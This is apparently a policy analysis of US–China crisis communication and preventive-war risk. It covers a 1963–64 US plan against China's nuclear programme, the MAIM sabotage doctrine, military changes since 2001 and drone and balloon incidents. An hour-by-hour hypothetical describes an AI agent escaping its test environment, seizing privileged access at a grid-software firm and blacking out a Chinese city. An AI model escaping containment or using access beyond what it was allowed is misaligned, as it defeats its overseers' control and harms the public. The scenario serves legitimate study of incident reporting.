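R Street's argument is strong against limits on what countries may build but much weaker against a binding duty to report accidents. A country that reports its accidents while its rival stays silent loses some face and perhaps some secrets, but it does not fall behind. The Cold War hotline, which R Street praises, rested on a formal agreement of 1963. Ruhl notes that in 1971 Washington and Moscow added an agreement to communicate about accidents involving nuclear weapons, and he proposes something similar for AI. The AI agreement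 might include notice of large training runs, which R Street would presumably dislike. Verification would still be a problem, because a government that receives no alert cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the other side is hiding something.

### A hypothetical alert, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and causes a blackout in a Chinese city. This hypothetical example assumes that the channel is working, that both governments staff it day and night, and that an officer may confirm receipt of a message without asking permission. None of these assumptions is settled. The example is set in winter, when Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington.

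| Hour | Washington | Beijing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, 2 p.m. | Saturday, 3 a.m. | The agent leaves its test environment and begins probing outside networks. |
| 3 | 5 p.m. | 6 a.m. | It gains privileged access at a Chinese firm that maintains software for the power grid. |
| 4 | 6 p.m. | 7 a.m. | Part of the city loses power. Engineers restore it, and it fails again. |
| 6 | 8 p.m. | 9 a.m. | Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to an account in the United States. |
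| 8 | 10 p.m. | 11 a.m. | The American company finds the agent's activity in its logs and calls the government. |
| 10 | Midnight | 1 p.m. | After two hours of argument about whether the case qualifies, American officials send an alert. |
| 10¼ | Saturday, 12.15 a.m. | 1.15 p.m. | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt. |
| 12 | 2 a.m. | 3 p.m. | Chinese engineers block the accounts named in the alert, and the failures stop. |
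| 22 | Noon | Sunday, 1 a.m. | Beijing sends its first considered reply, which asks who will take responsibility. |

The most dangerous period is from hour 6 to hour 10, when Chinese leaders have an American address, a continuing blackout and no explanation. The channel cannot help before hour 8, because nobody in Washington knows about the incident until then. It could save most of the next two hours if the governments had agreed in advance on what to report, or had allowed a first message that said only that something might be wrong. Before hour 8, a rule requiring companies to report an escaped agent at once would help more than any hotline.

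The 12-hour wait for Beijing's reply matters less than it seems to. American officials who remembered 2001 would expect to wait about that long, and they would know from the confirmation of receipt that their message had arrived. The engineers could act on the message in the meantime.

Chinese officials could also test the alert, whereas they had no way to check Pickering's explanation in 1999. They could block the accounts and see whether the failures stopped. If they did, that would confirm that the Americans had identified the right system, but it would not prove that the escape was an accident. A suspicious official might say that the Americans had probably started the attack, since they knew exactly how to stop it.

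If a Chinese model blacked out an American city, Beijing's first alert might take longer, because it would probably have to wait for the top leadership. A Chinese officer who can confirm a message from Washington might not be authorized to send one. Meanwhile, American cabinet secretaries might already be on television with their own theories, as Duffy and Mullin were in November.

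## Motives for preventive attack

A government that would rather avoid war may still start one if it expects its rival to be much stronger later. Fearon's influential 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains this preventive motive as a commitment problem. Because war destroys lives and wealth, there should always be some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute that leaves both sides better off than fighting. But the division has to last, and nobody can make a state keep an old bargain once it has become much stronger.

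In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany. A Russian promise of restraint would have had little credibility, because Russia would have had every reason to break it. Hotlines and incident channels are meant to clear up misunderstandings, but two governments could understand each other perfectly and still have this problem.

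### A worked case

Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 1 a period for ten periods. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the prize for all the periods that remain. The declining state has an even chance of winning today, so attacking at once is worth:

10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4

Now suppose its chance of winning will drop to 0.2 after the first period. The most the rising state can offer for the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. After that it will concede only as much as its rival could expect to gain by fighting over the nine periods left. Peace is therefore worth at most:

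1 + 9 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.8

The declining state does better by attacking, even though an even split for all ten periods would give each state 5 instead of 4, because the rising state would abandon the split after the first period. If the declining state's odds were going to fall only to 0.48, peace would be worth up to 4.32 to it, and it would have no reason to attack. The break-even point is a fall to about 0.44.

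These figures assume that the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead considers the most it could credibly promise its rival, which is everything except what it could secure by fighting. With a 0.8 chance of winning, it could secure 6.2 over nine periods. That leaves 2.8 for its rival, or 3.8 with the first period added, slightly less than the 4 the rival could get by fighting now. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows by 2.2, from 4 to 6.2, while peace saves only 2.

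The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the declining state's odds fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in nine equal steps, it would never gain by attacking, because the rising state could always compensate it for the small loss ahead. A sudden breakthrough is therefore more dangerous than a steady rise to the same position.

### Fear for Taiwan in 1995–96

In 1999 and 2001, neither side was trying to stop an imminent shift in power. The embassy bombing, the aircraft collision and the routine surveillance flights that led to the collision did not change who would win a war between the two countries, and retaliation would not have changed that either.

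The nearest exception is China's fear in 1995 that Taiwan was slipping away. Kissinger heard in Beijing that nobody could control a slide towards independence. That describes a commitment problem quite well, because Clinton could promise to oppose independence but could not bind Congress or a later president.

The military motive for preventive attack was missing in 1996, however. A state has a reason to fight now only if its chances are better now than they will be later. China had little prospect of winning a war across the Taiwan Strait in 1996, and its military modernisation offered some hope of better odds in future. Politics seemed to be moving against China, but its military position was probably improving. That gave it a reason to threaten early and postpone any fighting, which is roughly what it did. China's restraint in 1996 is therefore weak evidence about how a government would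 behave if it expected its military position to collapse within months.

### Washington and the Chinese bomb

In the only documented case of preventive planning between the two countries, US officials studied in 1963 and 1964 how to destroy China's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, later dismissed these discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that the discussions went much further than that.

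Bundy told the director of the CIA in January 1963 that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". By April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had listed ways to pressure China, ranging from diplomacy and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But the acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic" and warned of retaliation and escalation. The Chiefs thought that Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender.

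Kennedy tried to get that cooperation. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington with a proposal for commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required so many sorties that the Chiefs apparently suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

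Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made most of the case against preventive attack. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. He reasoned that China's leaders would stay cautious because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back. In the terms of the worked case, Johnson expected the odds to fall to about 0.48, while Kennedy had feared they would fall to about 0.2.

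Johnson's second study, in April 1964, looked at the attack itself. The United States might not know where all the targets were. China would probably rebuild underground, so an attack would set it back perhaps four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked strike.

The point about delay weakens the preventive motive more than it may seem to. In the worked case, a war settles everything for ten periods. If it settled only the first five, attacking would be worth 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The remaining five periods, at odds of 0.2, would add nothing (5 × 0.2 − 1 = 0). The total would be 1.5, compared with 1.8 from peace, so even a steep decline would no longer justify an attack.

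On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their recommendation the same day. Bundy's note of the meeting is in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). The advisers left open the options of attacking if fighting broke out for other reasons or acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also campaigning for the approaching election as the candidate of peace. He later relied on trade controls to slow the programme, much as Washington now restricts exports of advanced chips.

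China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had assumed that it would use plutonium, and had mistaken a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, so a raid on Baotou that summer would have missed the plant that supplied it. Lanzhou had begun production by mid-January, although Robert Johnson had information suggesting that the plant might never be finished. As late as 26 August, an American intelligence estimate said that the test would not take place until after the end of the year.

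Kennedy's fears about how a nuclear China would behave proved exaggerated, and Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. They don't claim to know what Kennedy would have decided, since he was killed before the second study was finished. The decision not to attack in 1964 was easier than a similar one might be today, because the officials who made it had come to believe that the shift in power would be small. Someone who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI would expect a large one.

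### The argument for sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose turning the fear of a rival's "strategic monopoly" into deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, explains that the vulnerability of each side's AI infrastructure is meant to deter both from making such a bid.

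Fearon's reasoning helps explain why rivals would fear such a monopoly enough to attack. A government about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might sincerely promise not to exploit it, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this commitment problem to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war before one state builds it. "Preventive" is the better word, because pre-emption usually means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack.

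Rendall and colleagues think states would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. That would resemble the sudden drop in the worked case. They also note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis there more dangerous even if nobody attacked a data centre.

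### Whether an attack would make sense

MAIM depends on leaders believing a threat, and several analysts at RAND doubt that they would (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025). A later essay by a RAND author, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less drastic, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would be enough. Covert sabotage doesn't deter a victim that mistakes it for a technical failure, and a victim that identifies the attacker may retaliate.

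Leaders would also have to know that a rival was close to success. The RAND essay argues that intelligence would probably not be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The experience of 1964 supports this, since American analysts had satellite photographs of large, fixed plants and still misjudged the fuel and date of China's first nuclear test. According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy stress that AI is digital and harder to detect. Uncertainty may discourage an attack, but it could also lead a government to attack a programme that was years from success.

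A lead might be less decisive than the argument for sabotage assumes. Fearon contributed an essay to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues report that he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, the lagging state keeps its deterrent and the shift in power is much smaller. Espionage could also keep the lead small. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from a project with wartime security.

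The damage from retaliation is the greatest difference from 1964, when China could not strike the United States. If each side lost 20 instead of 1 from the war in the worked case, attacking would be worth −15, and the declining state would do better to give up the whole prize. This is a strong reason for restraint if leaders see AI as one prize among others. It is weaker if they believe a rival's superintelligence would threaten their country's survival, or that they could carry out a limited attack without starting a nuclear war.

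Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than what the technology can do. Another RAND study, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, provides a framework of the variables that shape this risk. The newsletter Import AI summarised RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It described a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because warning leaders how much AI could change might also give them a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, though they may also neglect the risk of losing control of AI. Such disbelief is not a reliable safeguard, because in November 2026 the head of a leading laboratory could tell governments that far stronger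 models were coming.

Governments can also try to weaken the motive for preventive attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country leads in AI. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to use force to prevent it.

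The leading state could reduce the motive for preventive attack by limiting or sharing its new strength. In Fearon's model, it may gain from doing so because it avoids being attacked. Fearon compares this to the territorial compensation that European powers once allowed one another. Making such an offer look fair is difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one study in Hatz's review, it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance.

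## What has changed since 2001

The early crises ended peacefully, but under conditions that have partly disappeared. China's military was far weaker than America's, Chinese leaders wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the two governments held most of the evidence about what had happened. The table compares conditions around 2001 with recent ones. Its last two columns are judgements about whether each change makes fighting more likely once a crisis begins.

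| Condition | Around 2001 | Now | Effect on the danger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces around Taiwan | About 350 short-range missiles, no aircraft carriers | Three carriers, and strikes that could reach 1,500–2,000 nautical miles | Raises it | Strong |
| Nuclear weapons | About 20 missiles able to reach the United States | About 620 warheads, and probably over 100 missiles in new silos | Both ways | Strong on numbers, weak on behaviour |
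| Economy and trade | Economy about an eighth the size of America's; China outside the WTO | Economy more than half the size; each side can badly hurt the other | Both ways | Moderate |
| Military encounters | Four or five US surveillance flights a week | Chinese flights near Taiwan roughly tripled from 2021 to 2024; safety rules since 2014 | Probably raises it | Moderate |
| Authority in Beijing | Jiang could go abroad and leave Hu in charge | Xi makes all the key decisions | Probably raises it | Weak |
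| Public opinion | Chinese media could hold back an apology for days | Rival accounts would spread within minutes | Probably raises it | Weak |
| American politics | Angry Congress, new president | Both parties wary of China, friendly president | Unclear | Weak |
| Leaders' meetings | Bush had not yet met Jiang as president | Three Trump–Xi summits in 2026, a fourth due in December | Lowers it slightly | Weak |
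| Evidence about the cause | Mostly in government hands | For an AI incident, mostly in company hands | Raises it | Moderate |

Most of the military figures come from two US Department of Defense reports to Congress, *Annual Report on the Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2002) and *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) warns that official American assessments can reflect institutional bias and worst-case thinking. But both Defense Department reports describe Chinese weaknesses as well as strengths.

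### The balance around Taiwan

In 2002 the US Department of Defense thought China's air defences could stop only isolated intrusions and small attacks. Chinese commanders still coordinated their weapons manually. China's navy joined only a handful of exercises in 2001 and apparently cancelled its usual year-end one. *Chinese Military Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations task force report, put China at least two decades behind the United States in military technology and capability. The task force's vice chair was Prueher, the ambassador during the Hainan talks.

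China has since closed much of that gap near its own coast. By 2025 the US Department of Defense thought enough Chinese strikes could seriously disrupt American forces in the region. China had more than 500 satellites that could help it find and follow American ships. Army Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025) reported that the department expected China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, against America's 11.

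If a US president sent carriers towards Taiwan today, as Clinton did in 1996, they would be within range of Chinese missiles. In October 2024 a Chinese carrier group sailed east of Taiwan as part of a simulated blockade, so officials can no longer assume that China lacks the means to blockade the island.

China's ability to invade Taiwan has improved less. The US Department of Defense says the Chinese navy almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft to land a large force, and that Chinese leaders remain unsure they could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States. The department also says China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but with only a year left, that sounds more like a target than a forecast.

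Frequent exercises also make warning harder, because the more often Chinese forces practise surrounding Taiwan, the less anyone can learn from seeing them do it. China announced the dates of its March 1996 exercises in advance. Erickson (2025) reports in *The Pentagon's New China Report* that patrols were already under way on the day China launched its "Justice Mission 2025" exercise.

### Nuclear weapons

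The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, once compared China's 20 or so intercontinental missiles with nearly 600 American ones. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that China has about 620 warheads. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, gives the same figure in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but the two estimates are hardly independent, because Kristensen and his colleague Korda also work with SIPRI.

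Forecasts are much less certain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a 1999 American intelligence study forecast over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count that year was in the low 200s. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that official estimates have been too low, and quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces as saying that China had outpaced all of those estimates. The older forecasts were too high, but the 2020 forecast was too low. The Pentagon expected China's stockpile to double in a decade, then reported that it had roughly tripled in about four years.

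China's larger nuclear arsenal may help to prevent war. Deterrence depends on how many Chinese missiles would survive an American first strike, so China does not need as many warheads as the United States. SIPRI notes that even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American stockpile. When China had 20 missiles, its leader might have feared losing them all and felt pressure to use them early. Now that it has hundreds, waiting is safer, and an American president has to assume that a nuclear war would destroy American cities.

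But leaders who feel safe from nuclear attack may take more risks short of nuclear war. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that the nuclear expert Tong Zhao thinks China's nuclear buildup came largely from a belief that Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If he is right, Chinese leaders may expect Washington to back down more often, and could misjudge when it will. The US Department of Defense similarly thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to limit American involvement in a conventional war.

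The time available for a nuclear decision may also be shrinking. China is developing the ability to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. Its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If China could launch on such a warning, a false alarm would be far more dangerous than it was in 2001. For now, Kristensen and colleagues believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. China could not use those missiles for nuclear retaliation until the warheads were fitted, so the danger would be greatest in a crisis long enough for Xi to order that.

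### Trade and economic weight

China joined the WTO in December 2001, so Washington can no longer offer membership as a reward for restraint.

Both countries now have more trade to lose. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) described both leaders at the November summit in Shenzhen as relying on their personal rapport to avoid another trade war like the one in 2025. But each side can threaten to cut off what the other needs, as China has done with rare earths. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, thinks the old assumption that trade would bring peace has given way to the use of trade and technology as weapons. These threats may let a government retaliate without force, but they could also turn a small military accident into a confrontation over the whole relationship.

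### More encounters, under better rules

It is hard to compare how often American and Chinese forces meet now with 2001. The best recent figures count Chinese activity around Taiwan. The US Department of Defense gives two totals for Chinese military aircraft entering Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2024, 3,067 (from Taiwan's defence ministry) and about 2,771. Either is roughly three times the 972 recorded in 2021. The zone is wider than Taiwan's airspace, and Taiwan tracks approaching planes within it. Between five and nine Chinese warships were near the island on about 75 percent of days in 2024, up from 27 percent in 2022.

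More encounters need not lead to more accidents if each one becomes safer. The 2014 rules on safe behaviour and memories of the 2001 collision may have helped. But while the White House withdrew its destroyers in 2001, the International Crisis Group expected another collision to put both militaries on high alert and perhaps draw reinforcements to the area.

The US and Chinese militaries have also made modest progress on language. In June 2024 they held the first meeting of a working group on terms and translations, according to the US Department of Defense. Clearer terms should prevent some misunderstandings, although ambiguity helped resolve the 2001 crisis.

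### Xi's authority

Xi is less likely than Jiang to leave a crisis to a deputy, and his purges have made it harder to know who else could speak reliably for China. He has removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, and brought in officers from the navy and air force. Zhao says many top Chinese officials are uninformed about the country's nuclear strategy. Korda doubts that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states will receive accurate information in a crisis.

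Xi's power could also make a settlement easier, because he has fewer rivals to fear than Jiang did in 1999 and might be more willing to accept an awkward compromise. He has not yet had to deal with a deadly accident involving American forces, so both arguments are largely guesswork.

### Nationalism and the speed of news

In 2001 each government could tell its own public a different story about the letter that freed the crew. That would be much harder now, because people in both countries could quickly compare translations on their phones. Once an incident is public, the International Crisis Group expects officials on both sides to face pressure to take a tough line, making it harder to compromise in private.

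Governments add to this pressure themselves. During exercises in May and October 2024, China used official accounts and fake Taiwanese ones to exaggerate its military strength, according to the US Department of Defense. A government that has told its public it is winning may find it hard to explain a concession. But nationalism may limit Xi less than Zhao suggested in the subtitle of a 2023 essay, "Xi Jinping Has Unleashed Hawkish Forces He Can't Control". The Chinese government restrained its students in 2001, and it can still censor what most of its citizens read.

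### American politics and the friendship at the top

Congress has pushed presidents towards confrontation before, as it did over Lee's visa in 1995. Beijing's interpretation of American hostility may have changed more. In 1999 Chinese leaders could blame "rogue elements" rather than Clinton. According to the US Department of Defense, Beijing now believes that both American parties are committed to containing China. Leaders who believe this would more readily see an accident as part of a plan.

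Chinese leaders again distinguish between a president they can deal with and officials they distrust, as they did in 1999. *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (The Star, 2026) described a rift in Trump's cabinet over China policy. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by China Money Network, says Beijing blames divisions inside the administration for the latest chip restrictions and regards Trump as Xi's "best option". This distinction could help after an accident, as long as Chinese leaders believe the president controls the officials.

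At their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "we'll never have a problem" while both are in power. Regular meetings should make it easier to arrange a call and to judge the other leader's intentions. But Clinton and Jiang had exchanged state visits before the Belgrade bombing, and Jiang still declined Clinton's call. Washington tightened its chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the leaders' friendship has not settled their countries' disputes. That friendship would also help little once either man left office.

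### Companies may know first

In the 1999 and 2001 crises, the two governments had the staff and records needed to explain what had happened. If an AI system causes the next crisis, a private company will probably hold the records of what the system did and employ the few people who understand them.

A government could learn of an AI incident hours or days late. The company involved first has to notice the problem, and its engineers may take it for an ordinary bug or a customer's misuse. Its lawyers may want to investigate before anyone calls the authorities, because an admission could lead to lawsuits or penalties. The official who takes the call then has to realise that the incident concerns China. Meanwhile, the president may have sincerely told Beijing that the United States had nothing to do with it. If that denial turned out to be false, Beijing would find the true explanation harder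 to believe.

Each government may also doubt that the other's companies act independently. The US Department of Defense attributes a 2024 spying campaign against American telephone companies to a Chinese cybersecurity firm, and says that the Chinese military draws on commercial companies for space technology. American officials would have reason to doubt a claim that a Chinese developer had lost control of a model by accident. Chinese officials could be equally sceptical of such a claim about an American company with defence contracts.

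There is good evidence that companies hold most of the information about advanced AI, but little about how long they would wait to share it with the government in an emergency. Some might call within minutes, particularly if they needed help to stop the damage.

### Which lessons relied on American superiority

The main lesson that depended on American military superiority is that the United States can send a conspicuous force, keep it at a distance and wait for the other side to finish. Inferring China's intentions from what its forces could not do also depended on that superiority, as did part of China's restraint in 1999. The United States is still stronger overall, and the Chinese military sees itself as the weaker side, according to the US Department of Defense. But American officials can no longer assume that China will have no choice but to hold back.

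The lessons from the negotiations depend much less on the United States being the stronger country. In 2001 China separated the crew's release from its larger demands, and both governments accepted wording that each could defend at home. Washington let diplomats lead and moved its warships away. Two equally strong countries could do all of this. Officials can still expect Beijing to answer slowly and to doubt technical explanations it cannot check.

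Apologies would still be possible, but both governments might be less willing to settle a crisis with one. Clinton could apologise plainly in 1999 partly because few people would have thought the United States was giving in to a stronger rival. A president facing a more powerful China might worry more about looking weak, and Chinese leaders with more power might demand more than an apology.

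## Incidents over drones and other uncrewed craft

The 2001 collision was hard to settle because a Chinese pilot had died and China was holding 24 Americans. Many of the craft that now operate near China are uncrewed, so a similar collision might not lead to anyone being killed or detained. That should make a crisis easier to contain, and most of the evidence suggests it does. The main exception is the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, which hurt nobody but still set relations back by months.

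### The underwater glider of 2016

On 15 December 2016 an American survey ship, the *Bowditch*, was collecting two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) reports that the Chinese crew ignored American demands over the radio and sailed off, saying they were "returning to normal operations". The glider was unclassified and collected data such as salinity and water temperature.

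Two days later the Pentagon announced that the two governments had agreed on the glider's return, The Washington Times (2016) reported. On 19 December a Chinese navy ship handed it to an American destroyer near where China had seized it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) still called the seizure unlawful and said the United States would raise any further findings with China, partly through the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement.

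A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said the episode showed that the two militaries had "quite smooth communication channels", according to Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure* (2016). That was an overstatement, given how the Chinese crew had behaved, but the United States got its glider back in four days, whereas the EP-3 was returned in pieces after three months. The seizure was a near crisis at most. China had nobody to question and probably little to learn from a device that many navies use, and the Americans had nobody to rescue.

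### The balloon of 2023

American officials detected the Chinese balloon near Alaska's Aleutian Islands on 28 January 2023. It drifted over Alaska and Canada and re-entered American airspace over Idaho. *F-22 Safely Shoots Down Chinese Spy Balloon Off South Carolina Coast* (Garamone, 2023) reports that on 1 February Biden authorised the military to shoot the balloon down as soon as this could be done without endangering people below. On 4 February an F-22 shot it down over the Atlantic with a single missile. The Pentagon conceded that the balloon had posed no physical threat.

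On 3 February 2023, hours before he was due to leave for Beijing, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed his trip because of the suspected spy balloon. Biden and Xi had agreed on the visit in November 2022, and it would have been the first by a top American diplomat since 2018, according to DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023). Blinken went in June, more than four months late, KRDO reported.

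The balloon caused more trouble than the glider partly because so many Americans knew about it. China took the glider far out at sea, but the balloon spent days over North America and passed over Montana, which has nuclear missile silos. Donald Trump and Nikki Haley, both Republican contenders for the 2024 election, urged Biden to shoot it down at once. The House of Representatives later condemned China by 419 votes to 0, according to the Rockbridge Report. The intrusion alone cannot explain this reaction, because Chinese balloons had briefly crossed the continental United States at least three times under the previous administration without causing a crisis.

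A more dangerous incident had also caused less of a stir. In January, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Chinese fighter had come within 20 feet of a crewed American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. In early 2023, the reaction to an incident seems to have depended more on where it happened and how many people could see it than on how dangerous it was.

The absence of a crew also made it easier to use force, because Biden could order the shootdown without killing anyone. But the order gave China a grievance of its own. On 3 February the Chinese government expressed regret that the balloon had strayed into the United States. By 6 February it was accusing Washington of overreacting, according to Fortune's *China says Biden ‘overreacted’ by shooting down its ‘civil unmanned airship’* (2023). China's Defence Ministry gave the shootdown as its reason for refusing Austin's call,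 according to The Washington Times (2023). It may also have refused because China insisted that the balloon was civilian, and a call between defence ministers would have undercut that claim.

### A half-true explanation

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023) that the balloon was a civilian airship used mainly for weather research, and that westerly winds had pushed it far off course because it could barely steer. On 4 February, a senior American defence official called both claims false and said the balloon had crossed the United States on purpose.

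Later American statements supported China's claim about the wind. Within two weeks an unnamed official said the balloon seemed to have been heading for Guam before it went off course, Fortune (2023) reported. In September General Milley said that high winds had probably blown it off course and that it had gathered no intelligence, though he still called it a spy balloon, according to Taiwan News. If he was right, China truthfully explained how the balloon got there while hiding its purpose.

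Americans had little reason to believe the true part of the explanation because it came with a cover story. A government whose AI system malfunctions abroad could easily repeat this mistake. If the system was doing secret work, officials would be tempted to lie about its purpose, and the lie would discredit an honest account of the malfunction.

The balloon incident also shows that a crisis can occur without casualties, though their absence can limit it. The two governments exchanged accusations and called off some meetings, but neither prepared for a military conflict over it.

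### Drones that other countries shot down

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million American navy surveillance drone. President Trump stressed that no one had been on board, and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes how the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. In March 2023 an American MQ-9 drone crashed into the Black Sea after an encounter with a Russian fighter. It was the first time an unsafe encounter with Russian aircraft had brought down an American drone, according to *Russian jet, US drone crash over Black Sea, US military says* (Gould, 2023). That did not lead to fighting either, though the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia.

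Neither case shows what would have happened with a crew aboard. The closest comparison is from Turkey, which shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone, but after losing the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the two losses differed in other ways, and the loss of the jet may have angered Russia partly because it had already lost the drone.

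Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an experiment to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them at random into seven teams, and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to an imaginary crisis. In the scenario, a hostile state had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

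None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Several players on the drone teams still worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft.

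Seven teams is a small sample, but the three that lost a crew were the only ones that chose strikes. If the crew made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the same three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed plane's pilot had been captured or rescued, so the deaths in the wargame do not fully explain the difference.

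All the players and officers worked from the American side, and none of them had to face an angry public. The games also left no doubt about who had fired or whether it was deliberate. They are good evidence that American officers care much less about losing a drone than about losing a crew. Whether Chinese officers feel the same way is unknown, though China's restraint after the balloon shootdown suggests they might.

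### More drones and more incidents

If governments expect little retaliation for attacking a drone, they may attack drones more often. Lin-Greenberg found some evidence of this in another wargame. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that the side sending the drones may also use force more readily because it thinks the risk is low. The total danger depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. If an incident with a drone were a third as likely to escalate as one with a crewed aircraft, but there were five times as many incidents, the danger would rise by two-thirds.

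Drones are already a regular part of Chinese operations around Taiwan. China flew four joint combat patrols near the island in November 2026, and all four included drones, according to *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026).

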